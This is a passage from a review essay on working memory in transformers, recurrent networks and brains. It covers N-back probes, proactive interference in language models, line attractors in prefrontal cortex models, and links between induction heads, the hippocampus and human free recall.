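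Gong tested whether the models had this information by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to separate matches from lures. The score was the probability that a random match ranks above a random lure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own answers scored 0.63 at 2-back and 0.58 at 3-back. The probe scored 1.00 and 0.98 using the residual stream at the best layer. It also correctly identified 95 per cent of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches at 2-back, and 86 per cent at 3-back.

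The models had therefore computed where the repeated letter was but made little use of that information. A probe can't show why, but the information may be in a form that later layers never learned to use, or other signals may outweigh it.

### Sharpening attention and removing distractors

Gong then changed the models' activity directly. Dividing the attention scores by a number below 1 before the softmax sharpens attention. In the earlier example, where the target led two competitors by 1, dividing by 0.67 raises the weight on the target from 58 to 69 per cent. Sharpening the three most important heads raised $d'$ by a median of only 0.05, while making them less sharp lowered it by 0.32. Their attention therefore mattered but was already close to its best sharpness.

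The other intervention removed half of the information about letter identity from every earlier item except the target. It raised $d'$ by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and N that Gong analysed. False alarms fell from about 23 to 9 per cent, while hits hardly changed. Removing an equally large random part of the activity had no such effect.

A simple model of the decision shows why removing distractors might help so much:

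$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\,\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

$S$ is the difference that the target makes between matches and non-matches, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of distractor content removed. Distractors add noise with standard deviation $\sigma_D$, and lures also push non-matches towards the answer "match", which makes $\beta$ negative. The remaining noise has standard deviation $\sigma_z$. If $S$ is 3, $\beta$ is −1 and both standard deviations are 1, then $d'$ is 1.4 with all the distractor content, 2.2 with half and 3 with none. Sharpening a few heads removes only the distractor content that those heads contribute. But in the experiments, removing all the distractor content helped slightly less than removing half, which the formula doesn't explain.

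The large gain from removing distractors is weaker evidence for interference than it looks. Gong had to build the target's location into the intervention to spare the target, so the network received help with locating it, which was the difficult part. The precision account also predicts some benefit, because attention to a lure would retrieve a blurred letter. The failure of sharpening is more informative, but it is mainly evidence against the idea that attention is spread too thinly. If a head gives its highest score to a lure, sharpening only directs more attention to the lure.

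Together with the probe, these experiments make a good case that the models fail to use information they already have. But when they fail on lure trials, they attend to the wrong letter and also make a mistake in the processing that follows.

The required answer format may also affect performance. Hu and Lewis asked models to write down the retrieved letter before comparing it, whereas Gong's models had to answer "match" or "no match" immediately. When Hu and Lewis had models recite all of the last N letters, even weak models improved markedly. Writing out the steps may reduce interference by separating retrieval from comparison, but reciting the letters also makes the task easier to understand.

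### One attention layer and two

In the small transformers, the architecture itself limits performance. Gong trained 300 networks with a single attention layer and no residual stream, using 50 seeds for each N from 1 to 6. Their average $d'$ fell from 2.67 to 2.15 as N increased.

Such a network has trouble comparing letters, even if it locates them well. Suppose it puts half its attention on the current letter and half on the target, and training has assigned each letter a number. If A is 1 and B is 0, two As give an average of 1, two Bs give 0, and one of each gives 0.5. No single cut-off separates both matching pairs from the mixed pair, and other numbers don't help, because the average of two numbers always lies between them. When Gong forced trained networks to divide their attention in this fixed way, $d'$ fell to about 0. The network can detect a match only by changing its attention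 according to which letters are present.

A network with a second layer and a residual stream can use an easier method. One layer can copy the letter from N positions back to the current position, and the next can compare the two. Performance in these networks no longer declined with N, and those with learned position codes reached a $d'$ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N. Xiong and colleagues also found that a two-layer transformer could learn the task perfectly.

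Gong describes the single layer's limit as one of precision, but the results support only part of the original account. Replacing softmax with some other ways of computing attention weights made the decline less steep, so competition between positions does contribute. But how strongly a network favoured the right position over its neighbours predicted neither its $d'$ nor its false alarms on lures, and sharpening attention made most of these networks worse. Even in these networks, the decline depended more on how attention responded to the letters than on how precisely it located them.

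### Older information that gets in the way

N-back lures are one case of proactive interference, in which older information disrupts memory for newer information. For example, if a patient's blood pressure is 120, then 128, then 125, someone asked for the latest reading might wrongly answer 128.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave language models long lists that repeatedly updated the values of several categories. In the main experiment, 46 categories each received between 3 and 400 values in mixed order, and the model then had to give the latest value for each category. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. At first, most errors were earlier values from the same category. Accuracy also fell when the list stayed the same but the model had to report more of the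 categories, so longer input wasn't the only cause.

People can reduce proactive interference by deliberately forgetting old items. When Wang and Sun told models to forget the earlier values of a category, accuracy hardly improved, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. It worked much better to insert an invented exchange in which an assistant had already answered the question. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate after 150 updates as it normally was after 30 to 45.

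Wang and Sun conclude that attention filters to some extent, but that models can't strengthen or redirect it on demand as the prefrontal cortex can. They consider limited resistance to interference inherent to transformers. *Learning to Forget* (2026) also attributes the problem to attention, on the grounds that every stored item takes part in every attention computation and nothing selectively inhibits the old items.

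The gates that Soni and colleagues found are evidence against this explanation. Ignored items also took part in every computation in their network, but it learned to give them almost no attention. A transformer can therefore learn to exclude items on instruction if its training rewards this. The failed instructions are good evidence that the tested models lacked this kind of control over long lists, but not that all transformers must lack it. The invented exchange worked, which also suggests that the models could disregard old information when the right cue was present.

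Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, dispute Wang and Sun's proposal that models have a single capacity for resisting interference, which grows with model size. They tested 39 models and compared proactive interference with retroactive interference, in which new information disrupts memory for old. Resistance to one was unrelated to resistance to the other, and model size did not predict resistance to proactive interference.

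Proactive interference was stronger in every model, which Chattaraj and Raj describe as the opposite of human memory. But a later version of their paper, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), notes that the stronger kind of interference in people depends on the details of the experiment.

### How far the human evidence goes

Human lure errors fit the interference account, because they suggest that people remember the letter but fail to select by position. But they don't establish it, since retrieving the wrong letter and misusing the right one would produce the same answer. Gong acknowledges that behaviour can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers can measure the models' attention on every trial, but they have no equally direct measurement in people.

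Psychological theory doesn't clearly separate the precision and interference accounts either. Gong and Zhang based the precision account on Randall Engle's theory that people need attention to retain information despite interference. Gong later cited Engle's work in support of the interference account. Soni and Frank attribute limited capacity to the difficulty of learning a gating policy, an explanation compatible with both accounts.

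Models and people also differ clearly on other tests. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models several standard tests of working memory and compared the results with rough estimates for people. The table shows average accuracy for two of their six models.

| | 2-back | 3-back | 50 digits forwards | 15 digits backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
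| Qwen2 7B | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| People (approximate) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The models resemble people on N-back but are far better at simple repetition. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports a similar contrast in 15 leading models, which were nearly perfect at forward recall but very poor at backward recall. People can usually repeat about seven digits forwards and five backwards. The paper suggests that interference arises when a system manipulates information, even if storage is perfect. This would explain why only some tests produce a human-like limit in models.

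Proactive interference may also affect people and models differently. In earlier experiments that Wang and Sun cite, human recall stopped getting worse after a certain number of updates, perhaps because people detach old values from their cues. The models' accuracy kept falling. But Wang and Sun report no human results on their own lists, and a person tracking 46 categories through hundreds of updates might also do badly.

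### Shared architecture or shared training

The readout problem appears in all 15 models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all 15 are transformers trained to predict text, so comparing them can't show whether the problem comes from the architecture or the training.

The two-layer networks show that a transformer's performance doesn't have to decline as N increases if it trains on the task. The pretrained models have between 6 and 48 layers, so they are deep enough to compare two letters. This suggests that training on text is at least part of the cause. In text, knowing that a word appeared recently is often useful, but knowing that it appeared exactly three words ago seldom is. Such training might lead attention heads to search by content and later layers to make little use of exact positions.

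Details of the architecture also matter. Gong's two-layer networks failed at every N when they had no position code, or when they used ALiBi, which lowers attention scores steadily with distance. If two positions hold the same letter, ALiBi always gives the more recent one a higher score, so an attention head can't pick out the letter exactly two back. Among recurrent networks trained on N-back, a large LSTM solved every version, while a small one got much worse as N grew. A selective state-space model, a recurrent network whose memory updates depend on the input, got worse as N grew even at the larger size, so the decline isn't unique to softmax attention.

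But none of these recurrent networks learned from text, so they can't show whether the readout problem in language models depends on attention. One could test this by training a recurrent language model on the same text as a transformer, then checking whether a probe can separate matches from lures that the model itself confuses. One could also train one of the 15 models further on N-back and repeat Gong's measurements. If the model learned to use its position information, that would show that the architecture permits the solution but the original training failed to produce it.

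## Recurrent networks trained on prefrontal cortex tasks

The N-back studies could compare language models with people only on scores and errors. Researchers can compare networks with monkeys more directly by recording neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex during a task, training a recurrent network on the same task, and checking whether the network's activity resembles the recorded activity.

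Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied a decision that depends on context. Two macaques watched a cloud of red and green moving dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. The strength of both features varied at random, so the irrelevant feature often favoured the wrong target. Over about 287,000 trials, the irrelevant feature had only a weak effect on the monkeys' choices.

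Mante and colleagues analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals from small groups of neurons, in and around a prefrontal area that helps select eye movements. Single neurons were hard to interpret because many responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and the coming choice. They therefore treated the whole population's activity at each moment as one point in a space with an axis for every neuron. In this space, motion, colour, context and choice mostly had separate directions, although colour and choice overlapped in one of the monkeys.

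Mante and colleagues found that when a monkey was judging motion, information about colour still reached the prefrontal cortex but hardly affected the monkey's choice. They found no evidence for the claim, made by many theories of attention, that sensory areas weaken irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

### A line attractor and a selection vector

The recurrent network received noisy motion and colour signals and a context cue, and learned to make the same choices as the monkeys. Its population activity resembled theirs, and the irrelevant signal had no effect on its output. Mante and colleagues traced this to two learned features, a line attractor and a selection vector.

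A line attractor is a row of states, in each of which the activity stays put when no input arrives. The network's position along the row records the evidence so far, with one choice towards each end. An input pushes the activity off the line, and the activity then settles back, usually at a new position. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, give a formula for the distance moved:

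$$\text{change in position} = \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{i}$$

Here $\mathbf{i}$ is the push from the input and $\mathbf{s}$ is the selection vector. The formula comes from approximating the dynamics near the line by a linear equation, which splits any push into components that change independently. $\mathbf{s}$ measures the component along the line, which persists while the others decay. The components needn't be at right angles to each other, so a push at right angles to the line can still end up moving the activity along it.

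For example, suppose the activity has three entries: the position on the line, A and B. Motion pushes A, so its input is (0, 1, 0), and colour pushes B, so its input is (0, 0, 1). In the motion context, A feeds into the position as it decays, while B decays without affecting it, so the selection vector is (1, 1, 0). A pulse of motion then moves the position by 1 and a pulse of colour moves it by 0. In the colour context, the selection vector is (1, 0, 1) and the effects are reversed. Both signals enter the network at full strength in both contexts.

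PBWM, the model of prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, selects information with gates that its designers built in. In this network, the same recurrent connections select the evidence and add it up, and the selection mechanism appeared during training.

### One network for many tasks

In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained each network on 20 tasks involving working memory, decision-making, categorisation and inhibition. The networks had no built-in modules, but after training they could contain clusters of units that specialised in different cognitive processes. The networks often represented tasks compositionally, so they could perform one task by recombining the instructions for others.

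*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent neural networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) reports that such networks reuse dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns of activity that each carry out a particular computation, such as storing an item or reaching a decision. For example, tasks that required remembering a position on a circle shared one ring of stable states. Removing a cluster of units impaired some abilities but not others.

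The networks learned the motifs, but whether each motif had its own cluster of units also depended on the architecture. Clusters carried the motifs when the units' activity couldn't go below zero. Whittington and Dorrell offer a reason why this restriction, together with a penalty on activity, leads units to specialise. Suppose two units represent two independent variables, $a$ and $b$, which are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each unit represents one variable, adding 1 to its activity keeps it from going negative, and the squared activities add up to 2.67 on average. If the units instead represent $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, each needs 1.41 added, and the average total rises to 4.67. Mixing the variables therefore raises the penalty by 75 per cent for the same information. If activity could be negative, the penalty would be the same either way.

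### Fixed points in a two-state memory

A fixed point is a state that a network stays in as long as its input doesn't change. Line attractors consist of many fixed points, or near enough, in a row. A network that only has to remember one of two things needs fewer, and a single unit can do it:

$$h(t) = \tanh\big(2\,h(t-1) + x(t)\big)$$

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With no input, this unit has fixed points at 0.96, 0 and −0.96. If its activity starts at 0.5, it moves to 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95 and settles at 0.96. If it starts at −0.5, it settles at −0.96. The fixed points at 0.96 and −0.96 are stable, because the activity returns to them after a small disturbance. The one at 0 is unstable, because even the smallest disturbance sends the activity to one of the other two. A single input of −3 switches the memory from 0.96 to −0.96, where it stays until a strong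 positive input arrives. If training had left the weight at 0.5 instead of 2, the only fixed point would be 0, so the activity would decay to 0 and the memory would be lost.

Two larger networks could both work this way but differ in geometry. The resting patterns might differ in a few units in one network and in all of them in the other, and the path between them might be straight or curved. Both networks would still have the same arrangement of fixed points, with an unstable point between two stable ones.

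### Four recurrent architectures on the same tasks

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested how far each of these properties depends on the architecture. They compared a simple recurrent network with an LSTM and two other gated designs. They trained each design with two activation functions (the nonlinearity applied to each unit), three sizes and four penalties on large weights. They used 30 random seeds for each of the 96 combinations, for a total of 2,880 networks per task. All the networks reached a low error, except for one combination that failed to learn one of the tasks.

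One task extended the two-state memory to three channels, and the networks had to remember whether the last pulse on each channel was 1 or −1. Three memories have eight combined states, and the networks developed eight stable fixed points, roughly at the corners of a cube. Unstable points between the corners directed the activity to the correct corner after each new pulse.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks' geometry by finding the linear combinations of units in each pair of networks that correlated best with each other. Networks with the same architecture or the same activation function grouped together on this measure. The researchers compared fixed points by starting each network's activity 100 times near every fixed point and recording where it went. The resulting maps were very similar for all four architectures.

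Networks that generated sine waves gave a similar result. They all had one fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, and the arrangement of these points didn't vary systematically with the architecture. The last task, modelled on Mante's, required the networks to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. All the architectures learned something close to a line attractor, but the simple recurrent networks added up the evidence along a single direction, while the gated ones used many. Even the arrangement of the fixed points depended on the activation function in this task.

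This is good evidence that what networks share on these tasks doesn't come from the details of one architecture. The comparison probably makes the networks look somewhat more alike than they were, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues could only compare networks with equal numbers of fixed points. On the memory task they discarded the networks that didn't match, which were fewer than 10 per cent. All four architectures are recurrent, so the result may not extend to a transformer, which doesn't carry its activity forward in the same way.

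The tasks do not necessarily require these fixed points. The deliberately unusual networks in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* performed every task tested without them. The usual agreement between networks therefore seems to reflect both what the task demands and what gradient descent finds most easily.

Comparisons between networks and brains often rely on geometry, which is a problem if geometry depends on architecture. On the task modelled on Mante's, an untrained network could be geometrically more similar to a trained one than two trained networks with different activation functions were to each other. A researcher who used geometric similarity to find the best model of a brain area might pick the network with the right activation function instead of the one with the right mechanism.

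### Three ways to ignore the colour

Mante's network changed its selection vector between contexts, but there are other ways to solve the task. Pagan and colleagues, who include Mante and Sussillo, worked out which ones are possible if the line attractor points in the same direction in both contexts. Evidence must move the activity further when it is relevant than when it isn't, and the difference has three parts:

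$$\Delta(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{i}) = \Delta\mathbf{s}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}} \;+\; \bar{\mathbf{s}}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}_{\perp} \;+\; \bar{\mathbf{s}}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}_{\parallel}$$

$\Delta$ denotes the difference between the two contexts, and a bar denotes their average. The change in the input has one part perpendicular to the line ($\perp$) and one part parallel to it ($\parallel$). The table shows a simple example of each solution for a pulse of motion, with the same three entries as before.

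| What changes | Selection vector, motion context | Selection vector, colour context | Motion input, motion context | Motion input, colour context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Input, at right angles to the line | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Input, along the line | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

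In every row, the pulse moves the position by 1 in the motion context and by 0 in the colour context. The motion signal is present in both contexts, so finding irrelevant evidence in the prefrontal cortex doesn't distinguish between the solutions. They differ in how quickly context changes the pulse's effect on the position. The change is immediate if the input changes along the line, but in the other two cases it develops only as the activity settles.

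Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 recurrent networks from random starting weights, and most ended up near the solution that changes the selection vector, as Mante's network had. But the team could also engineer networks with any mixture of the three solutions. These networks performed the task well, and the usual analysis of their population activity gave trajectories much like the animals'. The resemblance between Mante's network and the monkeys therefore couldn't show which solution the monkeys used.

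The original analysis was also weak because it described the network by the total input to each unit, not by the unit's firing rate. It therefore couldn't detect changes in how strongly a unit's firing rate responds to a fixed input, which context can cause, for example, by pushing the unit close to its maximum rate. Using a method that could detect such changes, Pagan and colleagues confirmed the original conclusion that trained networks mostly change the selection vector.

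The engineered networks show that the architecture can implement all three solutions. The preference for one of them must therefore come from the way training searches the possible weights, perhaps in combination with features of the architecture that make that solution easier to reach.

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, reached a similar result by fitting linear models directly to the monkeys' prefrontal recordings rather than training networks on the task. Two models fitted equally well. In one, the recurrent dynamics changed with context, and in the other, the inputs changed slightly. The recordings that inspired the selection-vector account are therefore also compatible with its main alternative.

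### Differences between rats

To find out which solutions animals use, Pagan and colleagues trained rats to judge sequences of short sound pulses. Each sequence lasted 1.3 seconds and had 40 pulses a second, each from the left or the right and with a high or a low pitch. In some blocks of trials the rats reported which side had played more pulses, and in others whether high or low pulses were more common. Most rats took between two and five months to learn this. Because the pulses came at random but known times, the team could estimate how the effect of a single pulse developed.

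Recordings of 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats gave average trajectories like those of the monkeys, but the responses to single pulses differed from rat to rat. In some cases context changed the effect of a pulse almost immediately, and in others the change built up gradually. Even within one rat, the change could be fast for location and slow for pitch.

These differences should also show in behaviour. If context takes time to affect the response to a pulse, a pulse just before the decision will have nearly the same influence whether or not it is relevant. If context acts at once, its effect should be as clear for late pulses as for early ones. Pagan and colleagues measured the neural effect in the first half of each trial and the behavioural effect in the second half, so that shared noise couldn't produce a match. With two features per rat, the two measures had a correlation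 of −0.73, and the theory predicts a negative correlation. Seven rats is a small sample, but this correlation is hard to explain if the differences between the animals were only measurement error.

All the rats had the same kind of automated training and performed well, but their solutions varied along the whole range from fast to slow. The trained networks clustered near one of the slow solutions. A typical trained network would therefore be a poor model of some of these rats, even though it solved their task. The experiment couldn't distinguish the two slow solutions, so the rats may differ in other ways it didn't detect.

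### What makes trained networks more alike

Degeneracy, the biological term for structurally different systems performing the same function, is common in recurrent networks. According to *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Pals and colleagues found in 2024 that networks can solve one working-memory task in two qualitatively different ways, through firing rates or through the timing of activity relative to a rhythm. Which solution appears depends on the starting weights and the training settings.

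Huang and colleagues, whose results on task difficulty supported the contravariance principle, also tested what else reduces degeneracy. One factor was feature learning, which is how much training reshapes a network's internal activity. With little feature learning, a network keeps its initial random responses almost unchanged and mainly learns to read an answer from them. The table shows how each factor affected the differences between runs.

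| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Weights are low-rank when a few patterns of connection can describe them. In a standard set-up, larger networks tend to learn fewer features, which makes their dynamics less alike, so the effect of size is easy to miss. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the strength of feature learning constant.

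Feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike under the conditions they were trained on, but it made their behaviour on unusually long trials more varied, possibly because they had overfitted the training data. This is a problem for anyone using networks as models, because two networks that look the same in the usual experiment may behave differently outside it. The four factors also affected representational geometry and dynamics differently, so convergence on one measure doesn't guarantee convergence on the other.

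*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) objects that distances between weights or between dynamics measure only how widely solutions are spread. Establishing degeneracy also requires testing whether different solutions still perform the function under conditions they were not optimised for, and only the behavioural measure tests this.

### Whether a trained network reveals the brain's mechanism

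Mante's network showed that ordinary recurrent connections can select evidence without a separate gate, and that the resulting activity can resemble a monkey's. This made the selection vector a serious hypothesis about the brain. But later results showed that networks with other mechanisms match the recordings too, so a match is not enough to show that the brain uses the same mechanism as the network.

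Training more networks doesn't solve this problem. Most of Pagan's 1,000 networks agreed with each other, and someone who had seen only those might have taken the agreement as evidence about animals. If the animals vary, making networks more alike could make them worse models. Huang and colleagues suggest also using their methods to make networks less alike, so that the variation between networks matches the variation between animals.

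Whittington and Dorrell are more optimistic because they expect the constraints that brains and networks share to narrow the possibilities. Qian and Pehlevan give an example of how this might work. Their low-activity memory networks, in which the stored signal grows until recall, also amplified noise. When Qian and Pehlevan combined resistance to noise with a moderate pressure to limit activity, the networks best reproduced an odd finding from the premotor cortex, where patterns that account for little of the activity have an outsized influence on behaviour. This suggests why a brain might use such a code, but it is weaker evidence that the brain faces exactly these pressures, since they varied both pressures and then looked for the best match.

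Constraints that favour a single solution also can't easily explain why rats with similar training differ. To explain those differences, researchers need measurements that can distinguish the candidate mechanisms, as Pagan's did for fast and slow selection. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* gives some reason to think this is feasible more widely. It sorted networks trained on three timing and memory tasks into a handful of types, and could partly predict a network's type from its activity in response to ordinary training stimuli. Experimenters could record the same kind of activity in animals. To tell a changed selection vector from a changed input, they would have to estimate the selection vector separately in each context. Pagan and colleagues think that recording large populations of neurons simultaneously could allow this.

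## In-context learning and human episodic memory

Given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", a language model will probably continue with "Cairo", although the prompt never states the task and none of the model's weights change. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model has to find the relevant parts of the prompt, which is a little like using episodic memory to recall an event. In people, episodic memory depends heavily on the hippocampus.

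Researchers have connected transformers to episodic memory in two ways. Some have shown that the equations for attention are nearly the same as those of a brain model. Such a proof applies to every network with those equations, trained or not, but it doesn't show what a network will learn. Others have trained networks and compared them with people or with a model of people, much as Mante and colleagues compared trained networks with monkeys.

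### A transformer that matches a model of the hippocampus

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) starts from the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine (TEM), a model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. TEM moves around a grid of places and predicts what is at the next one. Suppose it starts at a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it now goes west, it should predict the cat, even though it has never gone west from the pig. To do this, it needs a memory of what was where and must have learned that going north, east, south and west leads back to the start.

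TEM represents its location as a vector $g$, and updates it after each movement $a$:

$$g_{t+1} = \sigma(g_t W_a)$$

There is one learned matrix $W_a$ for each direction, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. TEM stores each place as a vector $p$, made by multiplying every entry of the location code by every entry of the observation $x$. It adds each new $p$ to a memory matrix $M$ by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. When a cue $q$ enters this memory, the result is

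$$q_t M_t = \sum_{\tau<t} (q_t \cdot p_\tau)\, p_\tau$$

Every stored memory comes back, weighted by its similarity to the cue. This is what an attention head does, apart from the softmax. If the cue contains only a location, the observation that TEM retrieves simplifies to the expression on the left, and the transformer's counterpart is on the right:

$$\alpha\, g_t G^{T} X \qquad\qquad \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t G^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) X$$

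$G$ and $X$ hold the past locations and observations, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

| TEM | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Location code, updated by movement | Position code |
| Current location, used as a cue | Query |
| Stored locations | Keys |
| Stored observations | Values |
| Similarity between the cue and a stored location | Attention score |

The softmax sharpens retrieval. If the codes for neighbouring places overlap by half and the codes for diagonally opposite places don't overlap, the scores back at the start are 1 for the cat, 0.5 for the dog and the pig, and 0 for the frog. Without a softmax, the retrieved observation is 50 per cent cat. Multiplying the scores by 10 and applying a softmax makes it 99 per cent cat. The full TEM can also sharpen its answer by repeating the retrieval step, but the derivation covers only a single step without a nonlinearity. It also assumes that two further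 weights on each memory are constant. Whittington and colleagues think training would probably make them constant, because otherwise some memories would be easier to retrieve than others.

An ordinary transformer doesn't fit this scheme, so they made three modifications:

- Queries and keys depend only on position, and share one matrix. Values depend only on the observation.
- The query comes from the present position, and the keys and values come only from earlier steps.
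- The network computes its position code from its movements, using TEM's own update rule. A standard transformer instead gets a fixed code for each place in the sequence.

With these changes, the architecture can look up observations by location before any training. But with random matrices $W_a$, a walk around the square would not lead back to the original code, and the lookup would fail. The network therefore has to learn the rules of space, and it did so by training on many environments with the same layout but different observations. Its position codes came to resemble the firing patterns of the brain's grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations.

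The units that compute the softmax resembled place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire at a particular location. This resemblance is less surprising, because the softmax puts most of the weight on one memory and each memory belongs to one place. In a new environment, the units' preferred locations changed at random. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred locations of real place cells don't change as randomly, and suggest that other hippocampal cells carry a copy of the location code.

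Whittington and colleagues explicitly base their claim of a close relationship between transformers and the hippocampus on the mathematics, not on the similar activity. The claim therefore avoids the problem with Mante's network, where several mechanisms produced similar activity. But the mathematics relates a modified transformer to TEM, a model of the hippocampus that Whittington and Behrens had helped to design. If TEM is wrong about the hippocampus, so is its transformer version. We can also learn little about language models from the result, because most of them don't compute their position codes the way the modified transformer does. As Whittington and colleagues point out, people with major hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, so if language depends on anything like a transformer, it is probably in the cortex.

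In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) make a broader case, independent of TEM, that the brain could plausibly implement a key-value memory by dividing the work between the hippocampus and the neocortex. Separate keys and values would help explain why people can recognise a face as familiar without recalling anything about the person, since a cue could match a key without retrieving its value. They call these links speculative. One untested prediction of their account is that repulsion, in which memories of similar things become less alike, should be reversible, presumably because the stored content survives when its key changes.

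### How an induction head works

Whittington and colleagues built their lookup into the network, whereas language models learn one, which interpretability researchers call an induction head. When a token appears a second time, an induction head finds what followed it the first time and makes that more likely to come next. For example, if a text contains *lamp coat river* and later *lamp* again, the head raises the probability of *coat*.

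One attention head can't easily do this alone. At the second *lamp*, it can find the first *lamp* by matching the word, but it needs the word one position later. Transformers with two attention layers can solve the problem in two ways. One changes the keys:

1. At *coat*, a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and adds "preceded by *lamp*" to the residual stream.
2. At the second *lamp*, a head in the second layer has a query for positions preceded by *lamp*. It matches the key at *coat*.
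3. The head copies *coat* into the stream at the second *lamp*, which makes *coat* the more likely next word.

The other changes the query:

1. At the second *lamp*, a first-layer head finds the earlier *lamp* and copies its position, say 1, into the stream.
2. A second-layer head turns this into a query for position 2, where it finds *coat*.
3. It copies *coat* into the stream, as before.

Both methods need one layer to pass information to another through the residual stream, which the architecture allows. Training produces the matching queries and keys. The two methods can look the same in their attention patterns, because in both the second-layer head attends from the second *lamp* to *coat*.

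### Comparing attention heads with human recall

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with a model of free recall. In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one.

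The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains both tendencies by a mental context that changes slowly as the list goes by:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, and $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what the word contributes to it. The parameter $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes, and $\rho$ keeps the vector's length at 1. If $\beta$ is 0.6, $\rho$ is 0.8. CMR stores each word with the context just before it. Recalling a word can bring back both its own contribution and the context stored with it. The model then searches for other words whose stored contexts are similar. With these numbers, and ignoring any context left over from earlier recall, the similarities are as follows.

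| Word in the list | Similarity to the recalled word's own contribution | Similarity to its old context | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two before | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| One before | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| One after | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Two after | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The old context cues neighbours on both sides equally, but the word's own contribution favours later words because it entered the context only when the word appeared.

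Ji-An and colleagues showed that CMR's equations have nearly the same form as the induction mechanism that changes the query. CMR first finds the context in which a word occurred, which corresponds to finding the earlier *lamp* and its position. It then uses that context to find the next word, which corresponds to what the second-layer head does. But CMR has no softmax in these steps, and it updates its context recurrently, while a transformer has all its position codes available at once. As with TEM, the transformer and the brain model differ most in the position code.

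To test whether trained heads also behaved like CMR, the researchers gave language models 100 common words in random order, then repeated the list in the same order. For each word in the second pass, they measured how strongly a head attended to the word's first copy and to the five positions on either side of it. They then fitted CMR to these measurements by trying 4,620 combinations of its three main parameters, plus a scale factor, and kept the best fit. The head's CMR distance is the error that remains.

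The study covered 12 models: GPT-2 small, eight sizes of Pythia, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. All are small or old by today's standards. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average CMR distance was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. Heads that fitted CMR well were most common in the middle and later layers. Their fitted values of $\beta$ were high but below 1, in a range similar to that for people.

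Over the first ten versions of the Pythia models saved during training, the fitted values of $\beta$ rose while the models rapidly improved at predicting the repeated words. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so the change came from training. Nobody trained these models to recall lists, but predicting text may reward something similar. According to Ji-An and colleagues, a $\beta$ below 1 is the best policy for recall when memory is noisy, because nearby words can then help if the next one is missing. They also cite networks trained directly on free recall. Some used attention and others used recurrence, but they developed the same recall pattern as an optimal version of CMR, which suggests that the pattern doesn't require attention.

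### What a good fit to the recall model means

A low CMR distance doesn't show that a head performs anything like episodic recall. One head in GPT-2 attended most strongly to the earlier copy of the current word, not to the word after it. Interpretability researchers classify it as a duplicate-token head, which has a different function from an induction head, but CMR fitted it well too. This may be because CMR predicts a peak at the recalled word itself and equal similarity on both sides when recall brings back only the old context, as the table above shows.

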